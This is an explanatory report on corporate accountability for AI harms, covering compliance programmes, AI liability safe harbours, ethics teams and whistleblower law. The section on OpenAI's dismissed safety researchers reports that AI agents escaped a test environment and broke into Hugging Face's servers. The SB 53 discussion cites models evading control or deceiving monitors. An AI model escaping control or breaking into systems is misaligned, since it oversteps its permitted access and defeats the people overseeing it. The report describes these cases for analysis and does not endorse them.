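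A company normally loses this credit if high-level personnel, such as directors or executive officers, took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. The same applies to the senior managers of the unit where the offence took place, if it has at least 200 employees, and to the people in charge of the compliance programme. If the person involved has substantial authority but ranks below that level, such as a plant manager, the judge presumes that the programme was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. In a small organisation, this weaker rule also applies to high-level personnel. A company also gets no credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence to the authorities after discovering it.

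Since 2010, a company has been able to keep the credit despite a senior manager's involvement if it meets four conditions:

- The people who run the compliance programme report directly to the board or a board committee.
- The programme discovered the offence before outsiders did or were likely to.
- The company promptly reported it to the authorities.
- Nobody with operational responsibility for the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it.

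These rules answer part of the critics' case by making it harder for executives to commit an offence and then use the company's programme to reduce the fine, and by rewarding companies whose compliance staff can take concerns above the executives. How a company reaches a score of 8 matters for the same reason. A company with at least 200 employees can also reach it because a senior executive took part in the offence, which adds at least three points, but that participation would usually disqualify the company from the credit.

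Courts have almost never granted the reduction for an effective compliance programme. In a 2022 review, the US Sentencing Commission counted 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992, of which only 11 received it. Nearly 90 per cent had no programme. A good programme may still help a company avoid conviction, because federal prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to charge the company and on what terms to settle. Under their guidance, they assess whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since September 2024, the guidance has also covered how a company manages the risks of its own use of AI.

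The guidelines apply only to crimes, and most AI harms are not crimes. Selling a résumé ranker that disadvantages women could lead to a civil claim, but prosecutors would probably get involved only if the company had, for example, faked an audit or lied to investors about its results. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how compliance programmes are treated under American law in general than of what an AI company would usually save.

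### Directors, executives and the threat of a personal case

Directors have their own reason to want a compliance programme, because shareholders may sue them for failing to oversee the company. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts allow shareholders to bring such suits on the company's behalf. The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve claims, including that it had paid doctors for referring patients. The court said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board, including whether the company is complying with the law.

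The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006 and described two ways to breach it. Directors can utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, as anti-money-laundering law required. The bank's compliance system had not worked, but the shareholders' claim against the directors failed, largely because the system existed and the directors had paid attention to it. It included a compliance department, a training programme and regular reports to the board.

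Delaware courts have since shown that a programme below board level may not be enough. In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers followed food-safety rules and received inspectors' reports, but the board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court ruled that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas.

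These cases give directors of the company that sells the résumé ranker a strong reason to schedule regular discussions of discrimination and to read the responsible AI team's reports. They give directors much less reason to act on harm that is lawful. A board that hears about the career changers from the previous section and decides to sell the ranker anyway has made a business decision, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess those. The directors are also accountable to shareholders. If shareholders sue and win, the damages go to the company and often come from an insurer. A rejected applicant who owns no shares can't bring the claim.

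Criminal charges would hold individuals accountable more directly, but prosecutors often bring none when a company settles. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined about 300 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against a company, usually in return for payments and reforms. Prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in connection with only about a third of these agreements, and most of the people charged were not senior executives.

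These settlements often require a company to create or improve its compliance programme, so a programme can be a condition of avoiding a conviction as well as a defence prepared in advance. A programme may also help prosecutors to identify individuals, because a good internal investigation shows who did what. But it could identify people at the wrong level of the company, because an email from a middle manager who ordered a false entry is easier to use in court than a chief executive's sales target that made false entries likely.

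Garrett's figures do not show that compliance programmes cause prosecutors to spare executives. Prosecutors must prove a person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the problem of many hands makes that difficult whether or not the company has a programme. In 2015 the Justice Department tried to change the pattern by telling companies they would get no credit for cooperating unless they disclosed all relevant facts about the individuals involved. Later administrations loosened this policy and tightened it again. Some countries go further and make specific managers answerable for defined areas in advance.

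### Safe harbours in state AI laws

A safe harbour is a legal provision that reduces or removes liability for those who follow stated steps. Courts and prosecutors give credit for compliance case by case, and a safe harbour in an AI law makes that credit a general rule. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed several versions, but some of the most generous have failed or been almost entirely rewritten.

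Colorado passed the first broad one. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), developers of high-risk AI systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. If the attorney general brought a case, the court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care as long as it had met the act's other requirements, such as giving customers documentation, and any rules the attorney general had added. The state could rebut this presumption by showing that the company had been careless despite its documents. Edelman's theory would predict that courts would seldom look beyond the documents.

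Colorado's original AI act was replaced before any court could apply it. The state first postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI company xAI then challenged it in court as unconstitutional, with support from the US Justice Department, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) notes that the order was not a ruling on the merits. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

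The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes the presumption of reasonable care, which had served as a safe harbour, but also the duty of reasonable care that the presumption had softened. Developers will instead have to disclose information about their systems, a narrower obligation than protecting people from discrimination. The bill also states twice that complying with it is no defence to breaking other laws.

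The new act does strengthen accountability in other ways. The résumé ranker's developer would have to tell employers about its known limitations and risks, which should include what the data scientist found about career gaps. An employer that relied on the ranker to reject an applicant would have to explain the ranker's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. If the applicant sued under existing discrimination law, the court would divide fault between the employer and the developer. Neither could use a contract to shift its share of liability to the other, as long as the employer had used the ranker as intended. This weakens the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, because the developer could no longer use its terms of service to pass its share to customers.

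Enforcement may start slowly. The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026) responded to them for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He objected that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" did not bind the attorney general and gave businesses nothing definite to plan around. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the court's stay on enforcement also covers the new act. Until 2030, the attorney general must also usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed.

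Texas has gone further in protecting companies. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it has a compliance programme, though the state can rebut that presumption. A defendant also avoids liability if it discovers a violation through means such as testing, feedback or following state agencies' guidelines.

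One of these ways is an internal review, but it counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The law gives the example of a generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Following a framework is not enough by itself, although commentators sometimes describe the defence that way. The company's review must also have found the violation. This incentive is sensible in principle, because without some protection a company might not test its product in case the results became evidence against it, as the résumé memo could. But the defence does not expressly require the company to repair what it finds. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and a court might read the two together.

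In the résumé case, the company would probably not need the defence. Texas bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent. The data scientist found an unequal effect that nobody had planned. Under this law, the narrow definition of the offence protects the company more than the safe harbour does. Other discrimination laws may still apply.

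### Publishing documents in exchange for protection

Some bills would have offered developers more protection than either state. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would give developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the model's design, abilities and limits, and keep them up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct, and professionals would remain liable for their own mistakes. The bill went to committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

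Illinois considered shielding AI developers from liability for far larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It applied to developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train or cost over $100 million in computing. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its safety assessments. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

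This would have left a gap in liability for negligence. Suppose a developer writes a protocol with weak tests, follows it carefully and publishes the results. A victim could ordinarily argue that a careful developer would have tested more, but under the bill that argument would fail unless the developer had been reckless. The bill required the protocol to summarise the company's thresholds for serious risk but set no minimum for them. Developers could also agree to follow European Union safety requirements or give a federal agency access to their models for testing. Outside testers would be a better check than a company's own protocol.

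The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July, the governor signed a different law, SB 315. Legal Examiner reports that the law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours. It gives injured people no new right to sue, so developers will answer mainly to the state and auditors.

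In May 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described a bill that would have created a safe harbour for AI developers certified by private organisations. If a certified developer's product injured someone, the developer could have relied on a presumption that it had used reasonable care. Legislators removed the presumption in later versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 sets up a system for approving outside auditors and lets developers choose whether to hire one.

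The table shows where these measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What a company gains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Presumption of reasonable care if it meets the act's requirements | Delayed, then blocked; repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No presumption, and compliance is no defence under other laws | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
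| Texas, chapter 552 | Presumption of reasonable care for everyone; a defence for violations it discovers in listed ways | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with approval procedures due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for disasters it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it publishes safety documents | Stalled in the state senate in May 2026 |
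| Federal RISE Act | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product, if it publishes model documents | Introduced in June 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |

California's compromise is the most promising answer to the problem Edelman identified. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an approved audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company can benefit from a thorough audit, and the people it harmed can still ask what the auditors examined and what the company did with the results. If the auditors of the résumé ranker had compared only men and women overall, a court could give their report little weight in a case about career gaps. Edelman's study is a reason to watch whether judges do this. The judges in her sample were also free to scrutinise an employer's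 procedures, but over time more of them chose not to.

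## How a separate ethics team takes on risk without authority

A company can show a court or regulator its responsible AI team, alongside its policies and training records. Hiring specialists to look for harm also changes how other employees behave, because engineers and product managers can reasonably assume that someone else is looking for it. Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed did assume this. The assumption does little damage if the specialists can stop a launch or make an executive justify one. If they can only advise, their colleagues leave the problem to them but still make the decisions.

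### What it means to own ethics

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called such specialists "ethics owners". The owner of a corporate project is responsible for it, often across several departments, but usually oversees other people's work. In principle, giving ethics an owner leaves everyone else's duties in place, just as engineers still have to write secure code when someone else owns security. But security owners inherit established practices and measures, which ethics owners lacked in 2019. Ethics owners also had few outside rules on what to require.

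The researchers interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Fifteen interviewees had some responsibility for ethics as team leaders or senior staff, and the other two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. Nearly all said their roles existed because of outside pressure after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica. Many could not say how their company defined ethics or which department it belonged to, because lawyers, policy staff, researchers and product designers already did related work. Ethics owners ended up working between departments, so they had little influence over decisions that a department already controlled, such as when to ship a product.

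Metcalf and colleagues argued that three beliefs common in the technology industry absorbed much of ethics owners' efforts. One is meritocracy, the belief that people succeed in technology because of their ability, and that the same ability equips them to handle other problems. Companies with this belief trust engineers to judge the harms of their own products. An engineer may even dismiss a concern about their own work by deciding that the harm isn't technically realistic. Codes of ethics and training courses depend on the same trust. When something goes wrong, the company can blame one person's poor judgement and leave its targets and deadlines unchanged.

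Technological solutionism is the belief that a social problem has a technical fix. It makes checklists and bias-measuring software attractive because engineers already know how to use them. A management consultant told the researchers that AI would cause no issues if a company curated its data properly and checked it for fairness. At the résumé company, engineers could run a fairness toolkit, record the result and consider the ethics work finished without anyone having discussed whether a model should rank applicants at all.

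The third is market fundamentalism, the belief that the market will reward the best products, so in practice ethics has to pay for itself. A senior research leader said that if a review process adds no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried that the company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules that didn't exist yet. Ethics owners who accept these limits propose only what the business already has a reason to do.

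The researchers also feared that ethics procedures could make failure seem normal. They drew on Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers gradually accepted more danger while following their risk procedures. NASA at least knew which losses it could not tolerate, but technology companies had no such formal limit. Companies rarely talked about products they had decided not to launch, so they learned mainly from one another's public scandals, and an ethics owner arguing to cancel a product would have had few examples to cite.

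This interpretation rests on a small number of interviews, conducted when the jobs were new. The researchers did not compare companies with and without ethics owners, so they could not show that appointing one made anybody else less careful. Their theory also makes it hard to tell absorption from success. One interviewee had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic customers. A company that followed the guideline would refuse some customers it might otherwise have served, but a critic could still say that she had reduced human rights to a sales procedure.

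Another interviewee described a change that would widen accountability. He said that as companies matured, responsibility for ethics moved up to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who in some countries were legally liable. He thought they acted mostly to protect the company, but they had more power over a launch than the engineers and data science managers who had cared about ethics before them.

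Two of the researchers, Moss and Metcalf, continued the work in *Ethics Owners* (2020). They found that designers and engineers did not necessarily consider ethics part of their role, and that some colleagues treated ethics owners as a compliance function or an annoyance. Ethics owners also had information only about their company's users, which made it hard to learn how a product affected anyone else. In the résumé case, the users are recruiters, so a rejected applicant has no account with the company and no button for reporting a problem.

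### Persuasion in place of authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a closer study of these employees' daily work, Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most did or had done responsible AI work at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns. This makes the sample hard to interpret, because people with the worst experiences may have been too afraid to talk, while those who did talk may have had more complaints than their colleagues.

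The ethics workers found most product teams agreeable. Their main difficulty was a lack of support from leaders, which left them without the authority to require changes, so they relied on personal persuasion. One participant, whom the researchers call Dave, found out in advance who had influence on a product team and made sure those people attended when he presented his results. Another, Ayesha, needed engineers' help but could not message them too often without damaging the relationship.

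Some members of product teams treated ethical concerns as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. This is the study's most direct evidence that a separate team can relieve others of responsibility. Ethics workers also spent more time with teams that cared, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or irritated. How closely a product was scrutinized could therefore depend on its team's attitude, and a careless team might receive the least scrutiny.

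A fairness team can matter little to someone with power. A director at a large technology company said he had never had to consult its fairness team, though almost everything he oversaw needed automation. He thought that a small team could not keep auditing every product, that each department had its own standards, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The director was right that a small team can't check everything, which is a good reason to make each department examine its own products for unfairness. He did not say whether his department's launch reviews did so.

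Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at work. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is too small and informal to prove much, but it complicates the idea that ethics teams relieve everyone else of responsibility, because product managers can't hand a problem to a team they don't know exists. At such a company, the ethics team may assume that product managers are handling a problem they have never thought about.

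Frequent reorganisations made persuasion even harder. One intern's team had three bosses in three months, and he could not find out what his predecessors had tried. Ethics workers who depended on personal relationships had to rebuild them each time. Reorganisations also worsen the problem of many hands, because a manager who ignored a warning may soon have moved to another department.

Ethics workers could hurt their careers by delaying a launch, because companies judged employees by their contribution to targets such as revenue or monthly users. A product leader who ignored their advice faced no comparable risk. Dave had started the ethics work at an earlier company, but he left because he expected to be the person who would notice a serious problem and have to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protection for himself. He said ethics workers had to tell teams to cancel launches but were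 often too junior to make that decision themselves. Ayesha observed that the people most invested in the work often belonged to marginalised groups. Others pointed to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

A few participants described a better arrangement. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and if it identified a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the product. Most participants with such a process liked it. Others wanted something similar to the privacy and security checks their companies already treated as routine.

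Both studies describe the early years of these jobs. In later interviews, Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff relied on persuasion, although release reviews and legal risk gave some of them more leverage. Smith and colleagues found that people in product management were also unclear about their responsibilities, which makes it less likely that ethics workers were only airing grievances. But none of these researchers followed a company before and after it gave an ethics team a veto, so there is better evidence that ethics teams lack authority than there is about what more authority would achieve.

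### A test of whether an ethics office has power

Outsiders need a way to tell a team with authority from one that exists for show. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose a test based on a 1971 theory of power within organisations. An ethics office has power if it meets three conditions, each to at least some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the company, by influencing decisions about what to build and release.
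- The company can't easily replace it, for example because its members understand both ethics and the technology.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business.

An office that fails the test is merely symbolic, even if its members are sincere and their advice is good. The article's example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to consider hard questions about its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and made recommendations that Google's developers could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people criticized its membership, and the closure had no obvious effect on Google's products.

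The responsible AI team at the résumé company does badly on this test. Nobody knows whether the career-gap problem will lead to a lawsuit, and the team's memo describes that risk, but the product manager still plans to ship the ranker unchanged. The team is also replaceable, because a data scientist found the pattern and a consultant could have written the memo. The team is not central if the company could close it two weeks before the launch and still put the ranker on sale on schedule.

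Now suppose that large employers refuse to buy the ranker without evidence that it treats women fairly, and only this team can produce that evidence. Closing the team would cost the company sales, so the team can demand changes that help women. It still has no power to help the career changers, because no customer asks about them. Biddle and colleagues recognise that an office may have real power but cover only a few of the values the company advertises, in which case the company may still be misleading the public.

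In this example, the team's power comes from customers. It could also come from a government that requires ethical standards, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or employees with rare skills. The article warns that all of these pressures are hard to sustain.

The article also lists questions that journalists, auditors and regulators could ask. The most useful ones are about past conduct, such as whether the office has ever refused to approve a project and whether other departments obey its requirements. A cancelled launch is harder to fake than a written policy giving the office a veto. Other questions cover the office's budget, who can dismiss its members and whether former employees may criticise the company. If a company advertises its ethics office but won't answer such questions, Biddle and colleagues see reason to suspect the office is symbolic, though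 they accept that the suspicion could be wrong.

The test ties power too closely to being indispensable. A reviewer who can block unsafe products may have a great deal of power, but dismissing that reviewer would speed up the company's main business, at least until something went wrong. The condition about disruption works much better for an office whose approval customers or regulators demand than for one that protects the public by slowing the company down.

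Giving an ethics office power inside the company also doesn't guarantee accountability. Biddle and colleagues note that a powerful ethics office could cover up misconduct. Even an honest office may report only to the executive who approved the launch, and that executive may answer to nobody.

### Teams that companies have closed

The cuts to ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 were part of a longer run of closures and departures at large AI companies.

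| Company | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of the Ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a research paper. She said Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. |
| Google | February 2021 | Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. |
| Meta | September 2022 | Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen members. |
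| Microsoft | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. |
| Meta | November 2023 | Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control highly capable AI, after both its leaders left. |
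| OpenAI | October 2024 | OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on its readiness for highly capable AI. |

These events show that executives can remove the people who review their decisions. A team they can remove is a poor forum for holding them accountable, however good its research. Biddle and colleagues go further and treat closures that caused no obvious disruption as evidence that the offices were never central. This is plausible for an advisory council that met rarely but, for the reason given above, less convincing for a team whose job was to raise objections.

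The closures do not prove that the companies examined fewer harms. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time, and Meta said the staff it moved would continue to support responsible AI work. Moving specialists into product teams could help by making those teams responsible for examining harms. To find out, an outsider would need to know who took over the old team's questions and whether product managers had to answer them. News coverage is little help, because reporters are more likely to cover a closure than a review office that keeps working.

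### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 raised the issue again. In July, the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for developers. It then let researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. The three people dismissed were Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR, Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October.

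OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI had not publicly described any specific violation when the dispute began.

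On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies giving their side. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) say they acted within the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI implied on his exit call that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

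OpenAI's complaint against Wang concerned an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that the department did not. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared and why that justified firing them. The lawmakers gave the company until 13 November to reply. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

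Outsiders can't tell from these accounts why OpenAI fired the researchers, and both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while pursuing a legitimate concern. Disappearing messages might hide a leak, or they might be an ordinary privacy setting. An AI company needs rules about sensitive information, and it would probably give outside evaluators less access if its staff ignored those rules. Google also cited its security policies when it fired Mitchell. The similarity might suggest that security was a pretext, but people who investigate a company's failures also handle more secrets than most of their colleagues, so they have more opportunities to break the rules.

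OpenAI itself investigated and dismissed the researchers, and it announced the result without giving the public enough detail to check it. Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from raising concerns if they can't tell which rule their colleagues broke. The researchers say the dismissals have already had this effect, but they have an interest in saying so. Accounts from current employees, or a fall in the number of concerns that reach OpenAI's oversight bodies, would be better evidence.

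The lawmakers' letter also alleges, citing the *New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised the risk as a company would want them to, but the executives could overrule them without explaining the decision to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

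### Whom California's SB 53 protects

Ali and colleagues suggested stronger whistleblower protection for ethics workers, and California has since provided it for some of them. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started training an AI model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

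SB 53 bans retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports, with reasonable cause, that the developer has violated the law's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An example of such a risk is a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

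Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a covered employee by their job, as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher who tests whether a model can escape human control clearly qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software and discovers by chance that a model is deceiving its monitors may not. The engineer could argue that fixing safety problems is part of every engineer's job, but the section does not define how far "responsible for" extends. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version of the bill that referred simply to "an employee".

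Engineers outside the safety team still have some protection. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the older law should protect an engineer who reports that the company has ignored its framework.

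SB 53's job-based definition of a covered employee matters most when a danger is legal. The law protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk even if it breaks no rule, but an engineer outside the definition may have no protection. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally, update them monthly on their reports, and share those reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. SB 53 does not guarantee other engineers access to this channel.

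Protecting safety staff first makes some sense, because they see the most risks and face the most pressure to keep quiet. But the legal definition also repeats the idea that looking for danger is a specialist's job. An AI company has many more engineers than safety researchers, and some of those engineers will notice problems the specialists miss.

SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to certain recipients, including the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed probably count as covered employees, but SB 53's ban on retaliation would not protect a disclosure to METR.

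SB 53 would not protect the data scientist at the résumé company, because the company has not trained a model of that size and the law does not count an unfair ranking as a catastrophe. If the company were in California, the older law would protect the data scientist for telling a state civil rights agency that the ranker probably discriminates against women. It would not protect them for reporting that the ranker treats career changers unfairly, because such treatment breaks no law.

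## Why engineers and designers see harm as someone else's job

Whistleblower laws help only engineers who decide to report something. Many never do, because they do not see the effects of their software as part of their job. They may know that a model could hurt someone and still expect a customer, a manager or another engineer to deal with it.

This attitude comes partly from a sensible way of building software. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. An engineer who adds a speech recognition module to an app needs to know what to send it and what it will return, but not how its makers trained it, and the makers don't need to know about the app. This saves a lot of work, but it can also mean that nobody considers what happens when the parts are combined.

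### How modules divide responsibility

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) examines how this division affects ethics work, drawing on interviews with 27 people who had experience of building AI. They worked at eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 employees, as well as at universities and on open-source projects. All but one were men. They readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was the job of someone outside their own team.

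Participants' reasons varied with their distance from the final user. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, and didn't see how he could have stopped a customer from turning a pipe into a gun barrel. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not think correcting biased output was his job, since the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating what he took to be a fact rather than making excuses.

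Responsible AI assessments included questions that many of these engineers thought someone else should answer. One man did no ethics work because nobody had given him time for it. A user researcher left the assessment to software engineers because it was not his role, though he suspected that his conversations with customers made him a better person to complete it. A student building software to detect cancer struggled to judge the limits of his data because he did not know what the X-ray machine behind it looked like. An engineer working on a body scanner felt he was overstepping by answering the questions about the whole product and business.

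Tasks that were not part of anyone's module often went to people with little power. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a short document describing a model's uses and limits.

An engineer can reasonably decline to answer for every use of a general tool, but this becomes a problem when the next person declines too. The translation engineer trusted later engineers to deal with bias, but only because he assumed that anyone in the field would know about it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain.

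Modular software is probably not the only cause, and Widder and Nafus accept that profit also matters. Their participants did act on some harms, especially when they thought of their work as something other than engineering. The body-scanner team tested the product on themselves and shared their reactions, which made ethical concerns easier to discuss. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition.

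One participant watched videos from a potential client who wanted software to track garment workers' movements. The workers worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and she realised the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. The delay may have protected the workers, but it also meant nobody had to decide openly whether the company should sell such software, so a board or regulator would have had no decision to examine.

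Responsibility can also fade after launch. *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, which reports on research at a major AI company in 2020 and 2021, notes that tech workers are rarely asked how they understand ethical AI. Interviews from the same years at a multinational technology company suggest that it is hard to get engineers to take responsibility for the mundane maintenance that AI products depend on. Products and business relationships keep changing, so a fixed list of duties can go out of date. Someone would have to check the résumé ranker again each time the company retrained it, perhaps long after the people who chose the data had moved to other projects.

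### Answering from where you stand

Ethics checklists often assume that the person filling them in can see and control the whole system. Widder and Nafus prefer the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", which starts from what people can know and do in their own position and from their relationships with others. They describe three ways to apply it.

The most modest option keeps the work divided into modules. Each person adds what they know to a model card that accompanies the model, and a manager decides who fills in which part. This would be easy to introduce, but people outside the supply chain, such as rejected applicants, would still have no say.

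Companies could also strengthen the connections between modules by asking their suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it were paid fairly. Contracts could require an answer. The company behind the résumé ranker could ask the maker of its general-purpose model how that model treats career gaps, and employers could ask the company the same question about its ranker.

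The most radical approach is to develop software with the people who will use it instead of trying to build for everyone. Widder and Nafus cite a North Carolina project to create a patient intake form. Its team met community healthcare workers every week for 19 months and then every two weeks for another six, a pace few AI companies would accept.

Of these proposals, stronger connections seem the most practical for a company that sells to other businesses, because its customers can refuse to buy. However, Widder and Nafus did not test any of them.

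### What happens when engineers object

Engineers who do see preventing a harm as their job often find they can't do much about it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind, but the study was not limited to AI. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

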